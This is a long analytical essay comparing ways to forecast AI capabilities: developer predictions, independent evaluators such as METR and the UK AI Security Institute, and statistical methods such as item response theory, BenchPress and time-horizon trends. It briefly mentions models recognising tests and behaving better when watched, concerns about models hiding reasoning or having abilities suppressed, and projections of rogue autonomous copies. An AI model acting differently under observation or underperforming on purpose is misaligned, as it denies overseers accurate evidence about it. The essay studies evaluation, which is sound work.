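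Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom classify them as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with customers, so a developer with realistic material can get a more accurate result.

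Developers can also study uses that outsiders never see. OpenAI used about 120,000 records of its employees' work with a coding agent to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Running an untested agent on live systems could have caused the harm the researchers wanted to predict, so a second model simulated the tools' responses. Once this second model had access to the original records and code, a third model could no longer tell simulated work from real work.

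Developers still cannot foresee every kind of failure. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only after a model is exposed to the full range of real use. The developer is again the first to see the evidence, but by then the model has already been released.

### Growth and progress

Developers have a patchier record on the larger questions that investors and governments care about. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but demand grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in early 2026. The annualised figures exaggerate the error somewhat. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling each quarter, while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8, so after one quarter demand would have been about 1.7 times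 the plan. That is still a large error for a company that has to order its computers well in advance.

Other companies expected too much. ChatGPT came close to a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to a July 2026 report by iXBT.com, a Russian technology site. The same month, PYMNTS reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had found AI agents advancing more slowly than he expected. Three cases are too few to establish a bias in either direction, but they suggest that inside knowledge of a model is little help in predicting how many people will want it, which also depends on prices, rivals and customers' habits.

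A defender of the developers could object that executives' public statements are meant for investors, employees and the press, and are not the forecasts their researchers make. This is fair in Zuckerberg's case. The figure for ChatGPT was a plan, and companies may set ambitious targets without believing they will meet them. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's capacity, since the company had a strong reason to get the number right and suffered a shortage when it was wrong. A cautious company might still build for less growth than it expects, because idle computers are expensive.

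But if the researchers' private forecasts are better, the developers have to show it. Most of the forecasts they have published concern their own next model, a few weeks or months ahead. A company that keeps its long-range forecasts private can later release the successful ones and leave the rest unpublished. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the GPT-5.4 study even though its main hypothesis failed.

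### What developers have to forecast

European rules may produce some of the missing forecasts. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must write a safety framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the company's current model. For each such risk, Measure 1.1 requires "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their models has reached.

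These estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions, and companies may base them partly on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Companies must state their assumptions and uncertainties and, after a release, make their best efforts to collect information that bears on the estimates.

Other parts of the Code call for predictions with shorter lead times. Before putting a model on the market, a company must estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, although it can express these estimates in words such as "moderate". In its report on the model, the company must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in abilities and behaviour. If the company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further.

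Companies could meet the requirement for a range of dates with an answer as broad as "between 2027 and 2030", which would be hard to prove wrong for years. A probability for each quarter could be scored much sooner. Each company also defines its own tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to different events. Companies send the complete framework to the EU's AI Office, but Measure 1.1 does not require anyone to publish the estimates or score them later. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for errors in risk assessment, and it gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A company can know that accuracy only if it has checked its old estimates against what happened.

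## The case for independent evaluators

A developer that keeps an honest record of its forecasts is still assessing its own work, and the record covers only its own models. Independent evaluators can test every developer's models by the same method. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models, made in partnership with those companies, and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, made without any company's involvement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading systems. Results like these can show whether a sudden improvement is limited to one company or extends across the industry.

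Evaluators can also publish findings that a company would not welcome. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research, it found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, and it said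 so in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

Evaluators have no model to sell, so their standing depends on being right. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, as saying that its job is to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". Their incentive to be right is a good reason to trust evaluators on matters that other people can check, which so far are mostly measurements.

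### Measuring and predicting

A measurement of what a model did on a set of tasks becomes a prediction when someone applies it to other tasks, real users or the model's successors.

METR publishes both measurements and projections. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures public models by the length of task that they complete half the time. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR lists extrapolation among the inputs to its risk assessments, and it published a projection with a date and a number that same month.

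The AI Security Institute measures models and fits trends to the results, but it does not forecast. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, calls the curve "an imperfect model" and says that it is not a prediction. The paper also says that the institute tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, but a past rate can help with that only if it indicates something about the coming months.

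Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a capabilities index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. It has also collected other people's forecasts. In 2024 the AI Security Institute paid it to explore AI researchers' differing predictions about the automation of their own work.

A sound measurement can still lead to a badly wrong prediction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives him some support. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But by May, a public model had already passed a 50% success rate on METR's 16-hour tasks. METR itself had warned of this gap, and so treated its benchmark results as a rough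 upper bound on real-world ability.

METR has also begun to measure less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of them useful.

### Who should build the tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford paper, ask a neighbouring question. They want to know who should build the tests, and they compare four arrangements:

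- A government institute builds the test itself, which gives it independence, security and access to classified information, but costs a lot and does little to help other evaluators develop.
- The institute hires outside experts to work with it, which adds specialist knowledge and the cost of coordination.
- Public bodies, foundations or AI companies pay third parties to work independently, which leaves room for experiment and replication but weakens quality control.
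- The AI company builds the test, which is cheap and draws on great expertise, but the company has an interest in a favourable result.

To choose among them, the paper promises nine criteria and numbers eight. Four concern the risk and four the method of testing. They carry over to predictions unevenly:

| Criterion for building a test | What becomes of it for a prediction |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk, such as virology | Still needed |
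| Clearance to see secret information | Needed only if the prediction rests on such information |
| Urgency | Turns into a deadline, since a forecast is useless after the decision |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Still needed |
| Access to the model | Still needed, and for a future model it must include the training plans |
| Cost of development | Matters less, because forecasting is cheap once the test results exist |
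| Skill with the testing method | Gives way to skill in estimating probabilities |
| Ease of verification | Becomes easier to meet if the forecast has a date and a number |

Thurnherr and colleagues apply their criteria in two steps, asking who is able to build a test and then who among those is suitable. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government institutes. For a test of whether a model helps people to use information that is not secret, they would pay several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify. (Some of the paper's authors work for evaluators that might receive such work.)

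Verification matters because it can partly make up for a conflict of interest. A company's interest in a test result does less harm if a public body would soon notice that the test did not work. This suggests that developers can reasonably be trusted to forecast next month's benchmark scores, because a bad forecast will soon be obvious. It also suggests trusting them much less to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because a bad estimate would not be discovered in time. The case for an independent predictor on such questions holds even without evidence that evaluators forecast better.

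### The record so far

Evaluators need a track record on questions that can be checked, but theirs is limited to some trends, one formal projection and a few personal estimates. No evaluator appears to have published a scored series of forecasts.

The AI Security Institute tracks how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. Its staff give each model self-contained hacking tasks and estimate how long a task can be, in expert working time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 their internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. In May they reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but they could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new, faster trend.

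The revisions are large enough to change a government's plans. The Institute put Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 16 minutes, which over a year would grow to about 45 minutes at the November rate and about an hour and a half at the February rate. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

The Institute made no forecast, so it can't be faulted for a failed one. But a minister who had extended its November trend would have overestimated how much time was left. The Institute had also checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model, and found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That range describes how well the curve fits past models, and it was little help in predicting how far the next two models would depart from the curve.

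In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It extrapolated past growth to a "worst-case" figure of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR concluded that, if the trend held, AI agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on their own as rogue copies.

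Anthropic's models soon reached a similar level. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and listed "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Neither figure refutes the projection, which covered only one other company and assumed no break in the trend. Still, only 2.5% of METR's simulated outcomes exceeded the upper bound it chose, and Mythos Preview was past that bound about a month after the target date. METR had acknowledged that it had only about eight months' experience making such projections.

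METR's staff did better in an informal poll around the time of that report. Twelve of them gave an average probability of 68% that the longest time horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave 29% for more than 32 hours. If "at least 16 hours" counts as exceeding 16, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.10, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast. It also beat the slower of the two trends METR was then considering, a doubling every seven months, which would have reached only about 10 hours by the end of the year. But the faster trend, a doubling every four months, would also have given the right answer, at about 27 hours, and one correct forecast from a dozen colleagues is weak evidence of skill.

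The poll was conditional on METR still reporting a comparable figure, and respondents put the chance of a clear result at only about 60%. They were right to worry, because models had nearly exhausted even METR's enlarged set of tasks, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as increasingly hard to measure, even after METR had added much longer tasks.

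A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how this affects scoring. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded her that this was much too low, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She deserves credit for correcting herself publicly ten months early. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range she had forecast. With a measurement that imprecise, even the final result might not show whether her first forecast was good.

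### How much an outsider can see

The main objection to relying on evaluators is that short and limited access forces them to guess, especially about models that do not exist yet. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break its trend, but OpenAI, not METR, knew whether either was coming. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's unverified assurances that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities, that training had not pushed it to hide its reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence against METR's results. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

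Evaluators who see only public models may also miss a change in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks that argument is untenable once the company's internal models are included.

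METR saw those models because Anthropic agreed to show them. For about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, its researchers studied internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice its earlier rate, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the evaluators changed their minds about an important forecasting question because they had better access. The researchers also reported that their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they got more detailed information, so they might have reached a different answer in a shorter visit.

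This supports the objection, but it also shows that an agreement can remove much of the difficulty. The terms of such agreements vary. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Anthropic could likewise redact non-public information from the autumn study, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

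Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions also mean that outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust, much as they would have to take Anthropic's.

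Some people want the law to require access for evaluators, because a company can refuse an agreement or offer a narrower one next time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) contrasts the voluntary commitments that the US and UK governments had obtained from companies with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office a mandate to evaluate models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate access on behalf of third parties or require companies to grant it, and that evaluators could work on a company's own servers to protect its secrets. Such rules could give evaluators access and enough time. To support predictions, they would have to cover more than the finished model, because a prediction may depend as much on the size of the next training run as on the results of the last one.

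Anthropic gave METR material that included forecasts of a future model's metrics. An evaluator with such forecasts can compare them with the results once the model exists, and could publish how accurate they were without revealing how the company made them.

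## The case for statistical models fitted to test results

The owner of a fitted model can publish everything behind a prediction: the test results, the formula and the code. Anyone who runs the same code on the same results gets the same prediction, and a sceptic can change an assumption and see how much the prediction changes. Readers of a redacted evaluation, by contrast, have to take it partly on trust.

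Some researchers already publish all of this. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) comes with 2,604 benchmark scores, the source of each score, and its code. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) comes with records of how 65 language models did on 109,564 questions.

Once a model has been fitted, making another prediction also takes almost no extra work. Researchers can therefore make thousands of predictions, far more than a panel of experts could, and compare them with known results to measure the model's errors before anyone relies on it. A financial or professional stake in a product launch can't affect the formula's calculations, although it may have influenced the person who chose the data.

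None of this makes the predictions accurate. That depends mostly on how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

### Predicting a single answer

An assessor predicts whether a given system will succeed at a given task. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write it as

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π describes the system, μ describes the task, and R(π, μ) is the system's score on the task. The assessor R̂ estimates the probability of each possible score r. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the assessor outputs a single probability of success.

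To build an assessor, a researcher runs the system on a large set of tasks and marks each answer. She then describes each task in numbers, such as its length or how many worked examples the prompt contains, and fits a standard classifier to predict success from these numbers. If the results come from several systems, she can also include their features, such as size. For a new task, she enters its numbers and gets a probability of success before anyone runs the system.

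Zhou and colleagues describe a successful use of this method in data wrangling (putting dates, names and other entries into a consistent format). Four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, performed the tasks. The assessor was a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, and it used features of both the task and the GPT-3 version. Rejecting every task to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

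Without the assessor, GPT-3 got about 552 of every 1,000 tasks right and 448 wrong. The rule removes about 206 of the failures and 8 of the successes, which raises accuracy on the remaining tasks from 55% to 69%. The assessor was slightly miscalibrated, since it gave each of the 214 rejected tasks less than a 1% chance of success, but about 4% of them would have succeeded.

The GPT-3 models' own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the assessor. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.096 to 0.122 across the four versions, while the assessor's were 0.125 to 0.144. But someone has to run the model to get its confidence, so this method can't be used to avoid runs that are likely to fail.

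The assessor's scores look less impressive against a good baseline. The largest GPT-3 version had an average accuracy of 69%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across prompts with different numbers of worked examples. If that spread comes entirely from the number of examples, a forecaster who knew only the average accuracy for each number would get a Brier score of about 0.15, and the assessor's 0.125 is a modest improvement on that.

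Assessors did much worse in the experiment for the PredictaBoard benchmark. Pacchiardi and colleagues took the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult academic questions. They combined each of four methods for turning a question's text into numbers with each of three classifiers that predicted success from those numbers. This gave 12 assessors for each language model, or 492 pairs of model and assessor.

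Most pairs hardly improved on the simplest baselines, with AUROCs near 0.5 and Winkler scores near zero. A few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. None of the four ways of representing the text was consistently best. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these performed worse than the simpler classifiers.

The assessors did even worse on BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions that they had not seen in training. Owners could safely accept fewer questions at each error tolerance, and the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were not the best here. Even on the familiar questions, an owner who required an error rate below 5% could accept almost none, which is a serious weakness if the assessor is meant to be a safety device.

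Pacchiardi and colleagues offered these assessors as baselines for others to beat. The assessors used only the wording of the question, though the benchmark also allows assessors to use a language model's internal activations as it reads the question. The results therefore show how little a simple classifier learned from the wording, and better methods may learn more. Language models are also hard to predict because a small change in wording can change the answer, and a model that solves a difficult problem may still fail an easy one in the same subject.

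### Measuring abilities instead of wording

An ordinary classifier learns whatever correlated with success in one set of tasks. Tešić and colleagues point out that its coefficients would change if the mix of test tasks changed, whereas a system's ability should stay the same. They prefer models that estimate that ability and compare it with the demands of each task.

Examiners developed the basic formula, part of item response theory, for grading people:

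P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. If a is 1, a system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and a 12% chance when its ability is two units lower.

Examiners usually estimate a question's difficulty from how other people did on it, so they can't apply the formula to a question nobody has attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids this problem with the ADeLe method, in which a language model follows written rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 scales. The researchers ran the system they wanted to measure on a set of rated questions and plotted its success rate against the level of demand. Its ability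 on each scale is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to one half. To predict the system's result on a new task, they rated the task's demands the same way and gave the ratings to a simple assessor.

This assessor predicted results better than assessors that used the wording of the question or a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks. The PredictaBoard assessors were weakest there, so this is good evidence that measuring demands is useful. The ratings can also help explain a prediction. If a system fails on tasks that demand a lot of one ability, its owner knows to avoid those tasks or improve that ability.

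Tešić and colleagues show how useful such explanations can be. They fitted a model of abilities and demands to the results of a contest in which 23 teams entered groups of AI agents to be scored in social situations. The contest was supposed to test cooperation, but the highest-scoring entries tended to earn their points in situations that didn't require it, and the organisers reported that the winner had used hand-written rules for particular environments. Someone who saw only the scores might have chosen the winner for a job that depended on cooperation.

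Some failures come from a system's propensities rather than a lack of ability. Propensities are tendencies such as risk aversion or a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cover them. More ability is always better, but a system can fail by having too much or too little of a propensity.

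They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless gambles on the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ, and multiply two curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a(bᵤ − θ))

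The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the ability formula, and A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the ideal band. The curves are steeper when the band is narrow, which keeps the chance of success at about one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the ability formula.

They tested the idea on 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text. Some prompts made the language models more cautious and others made them overconfident. Assessors that used only the 18 ADeLe demands had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69, and adding a rating for the temptation to answer beyond one's knowledge raised it by about 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings for three propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the assessor had not seen the benchmark, and improved predictions for 10 of 12 models. On familiar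 benchmarks the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

An extra 0.019 means the assessor correctly orders about two more pairs in every hundred. The improvement on unseen benchmarks is statistically significant across the 12 models, but all 12 were tested on the same six benchmarks, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate trials. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents that work for a long time or deal with other agents, but these question sets could not test that.

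An assessor can be useful even if it predicts single answers poorly, because the errors partly cancel out when averaged. Krumdick and colleagues used a form of item response theory that measures several abilities to predict a language model's scores on 112 tasks. Their method chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. In the simplest version, the most informative question is one the model has an even chance of getting right, since a question that is much too easy or too hard provides almost no information about its ability. After 16 questions, the predicted scores were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

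After 128 questions the error was still about 5 to 6 points, but much of it may be unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues measured each true score on only 128 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, chance alone would produce an average error of about 3.5 points. They also found that favoring questions that are short to ask and answer reduced the text needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

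These tasks were new to the model under test, but the statistical model had the results of 55 other language models on all of them. The method can therefore save a developer from running an established benchmark, but it cannot predict results on a task that no one has tried. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field.

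### Filling in a scorecard

A company that releases a language model may report its scores on 40 benchmarks, but a customer may care about one that is missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a method called BenchPress to predict the missing score. They collected public results for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

BenchPress fills the empty cells much as a film site predicts how a subscriber will rate a film she hasn't seen. It starts from the average of all scores, then adjusts for the model's general strength and the benchmark's difficulty. Finally, it corrects for how well the model suits the benchmark by combining two numbers it gives each model with two it gives each benchmark.

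The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds, log(s / (100 − s)), instead of the percentage score s. On this scale the step from 90% to 95% is larger than the step from 50% to 60%, which reflects how hard it is to remove the last errors. The following example leaves out a step that makes the benchmarks comparable. If the overall average is 0, a strong model adds 1, a hard benchmark subtracts 0.5, and the correction adds 0.2, the total is 0.7, which corresponds to a score of 67%.

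To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, which is good because the scores themselves are uncertain. Repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and running it with different software can change it by more than 5. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time.

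A few numbers are enough because benchmarks overlap heavily. The main pattern in the filled-in table is general capability, meaning that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. A second pattern separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and online search. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two patterns explain over 90% of the variation wherever they have a complete set of scores. But their complete sets are small, and one has only six models, so two patterns were bound to explain a lot. Adding a third pattern made the predictions of hidden scores worse, which is better evidence that two are enough.

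A buyer is more likely to need predictions for a newly released model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this case on 27 models, using only the results of models released earlier and a few scores for the new one. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last of these figures makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of its errors are zero. The median of all 30 errors is then at about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 real predictions. The same calculation also lowers the paper's main result, an error of 3.9 points from five carefully chosen benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose those five using the same table they used to measure the error, and they warn that the choice may not suit later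 models.

BenchPress is much less reliable for some models than for others, and the error varies about 40-fold across the 84. It does worse on models that:

- do not use extended reasoning
- have low scores
- have few published results
- have no close counterpart in the table

Predictions for new models also get worse if the table contains only much older models. The developer's identity and the model's size made no clear difference. Predictions for a benchmark are worse when its scores vary widely, when few models have taken it, or when no other benchmark gives similar results.

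The owner can check most of these conditions before trusting a prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked predictions by risk, using several of these conditions and a measure of how much different prediction methods disagree. The median error in the safest fifth was 1.8 points. A developer could accept those predictions and spend its testing budget on the rest.

The hidden scores in these tests had all been selected for publication, many by the models' own developers. A developer may leave out a benchmark because its model did badly, and BenchPress could predict too high a score for it. BenchPress also predicts that a model will behave like its peers, so it gives little warning of an unusual fault. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the test questions before. A low-risk prediction can justify skipping another mathematics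 test, but not a safety test meant to find surprises.

### Extending a trend

A model that nobody has built has no scores, so forecasters usually plot past models' results against time and extend the line. METR's time horizon is the best-known example. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success. The curve is the item response formula with working time as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits a line to the logarithms of the best horizons over time and calculates the doubling time from its slope.

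If the horizon doubles every D days, a forecast made t days ahead is

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(t / D)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released its successor, Opus 4.6, 73 days after Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 207 days, close to METR's long-run estimate of 196, gives a forecast for Opus 4.6 of 320 × 2^(73/207), or about 409 minutes (6.8 hours). METR's doubling time for the period since 2024, 89 days, gives 9.4 hours. The measured value was just under 12 hours.

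The faster trend gave the closer forecast, but this comparison doesn't show which trend was right, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and contains both forecasts. The estimates for the two models are also on different scales. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, while the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes it. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the two forecasts become 5.4 and 7.5 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is above both forecasts on either scale, but the interval is so wide that the size of the difference means almost nothing.

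The choice of AI model matters as much. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and akimakimov gives the first measured horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex as 6.5 hours, slightly below its predecessor's. A forecaster who used the slow trend to predict OpenAI's new model would have looked very accurate. But METR's line describes the best model at any time, which on that day was Opus 4.6, with a horizon more than twice as long.

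At a lead time of 73 days, the competing trends still give fairly similar answers. Over a year they diverge widely. The table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and uses the doubling times that METR published in January 2026:

| Data since | Doubling time | Forecast after 73 days | Forecast after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 37 hours |
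| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 92 hours |

The same organisation produced all three rows with the same method, changing only the starting year. The formula is explicit and repeatable, but a person still has to decide how much of the past is relevant.

That decision was especially hard when the pace changed around 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months, based on only six data points. A forecaster who ignored so small a sample would have underestimated the pace, but one who always trusted the last six points would often mistake noise for a new trend. The post accepts the faster rate but expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on computing. METR's trend line can't account for that reasoning because its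 only input is time.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that when METR added longer tasks and removed faulty ones for the January 2026 edition, the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI models themselves had not changed. At the new rate, the horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold.

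The test suite also limits how long a time horizon METR can measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends on a few long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. Models had nearly exhausted even these tasks by February 2026, so METR could later give Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours. A forecast of 92 hours may be right, but METR could not confirm it with these tasks.

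*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers independent but only partial reassurance. It calculates horizons from a different set of machine-learning problems and finds that a single curve fits the results well from June 2023 to February 2026. The series starts too late to show whether progress was slower before 2023. It also relies on language models' estimates of how long humans would take, and it calls the lack of real measurements "the elephant in the room".

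Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so the ceiling of any one test limits it less. It estimates a single capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, as in item response theory. This lets a harder benchmark extend the scale when models reach the top of an old one. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a break in April 2024, after which the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before.

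That trend has held up well so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months at 15 points a year would bring the best score to about 166, while the slower rate from before the break would bring it to about 159. Epoch's September 2026 page lists GPT-6 Astra at 167. This is only one comparison, with a starting point chosen afterwards, but it is better evidence than exists for METR's trend over the same period, because METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models.

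But the index is harder to use. An employer can picture a task that takes a person 16 hours, but 167 points do not correspond to any particular piece of work. A single number also hides differences between models with the same total. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an earlier analysis of Epoch's data that found a general capability and a remaining pattern that depended on the developer.

### When smooth progress hides a jump

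Progress on a particular task may not follow the smooth trend in training loss or in an index, which makes it harder to forecast. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake makes it fail. If three successive models get each step right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, they complete 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the tasks. A straight line through the first two results would predict about 21% for the third model. A forecaster could do much better by recording success on each step, but many benchmarks report only the final result.

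Finer measurement doesn't always help, because a trend can also reverse, as it did when GPT-4 took the Hindsight Neglect test.

Still, some collections of scores have proved highly predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2023 study by Ye and colleagues that found results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 95% predictable. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found such predictions reliable only when the new model performs much like those used to fit the predictor. These findings are compatible, because a statistical model can fill gaps among known AI models and tasks very well but fail on a new AI model that departs from the pattern.

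Results can also look predictable partly because researchers searched for ones that did. Zhou and colleagues warn that researchers may try different inputs and outcomes until they find a combination that looks predictable. Someone who fits trends to 50 benchmarks and publishes the five smoothest will have an impressive chart, even if none of the five would have stood out beforehand. Readers can't detect this from the published code unless the researcher also publishes the other 45 trends.

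## The case for human experts and forecasters

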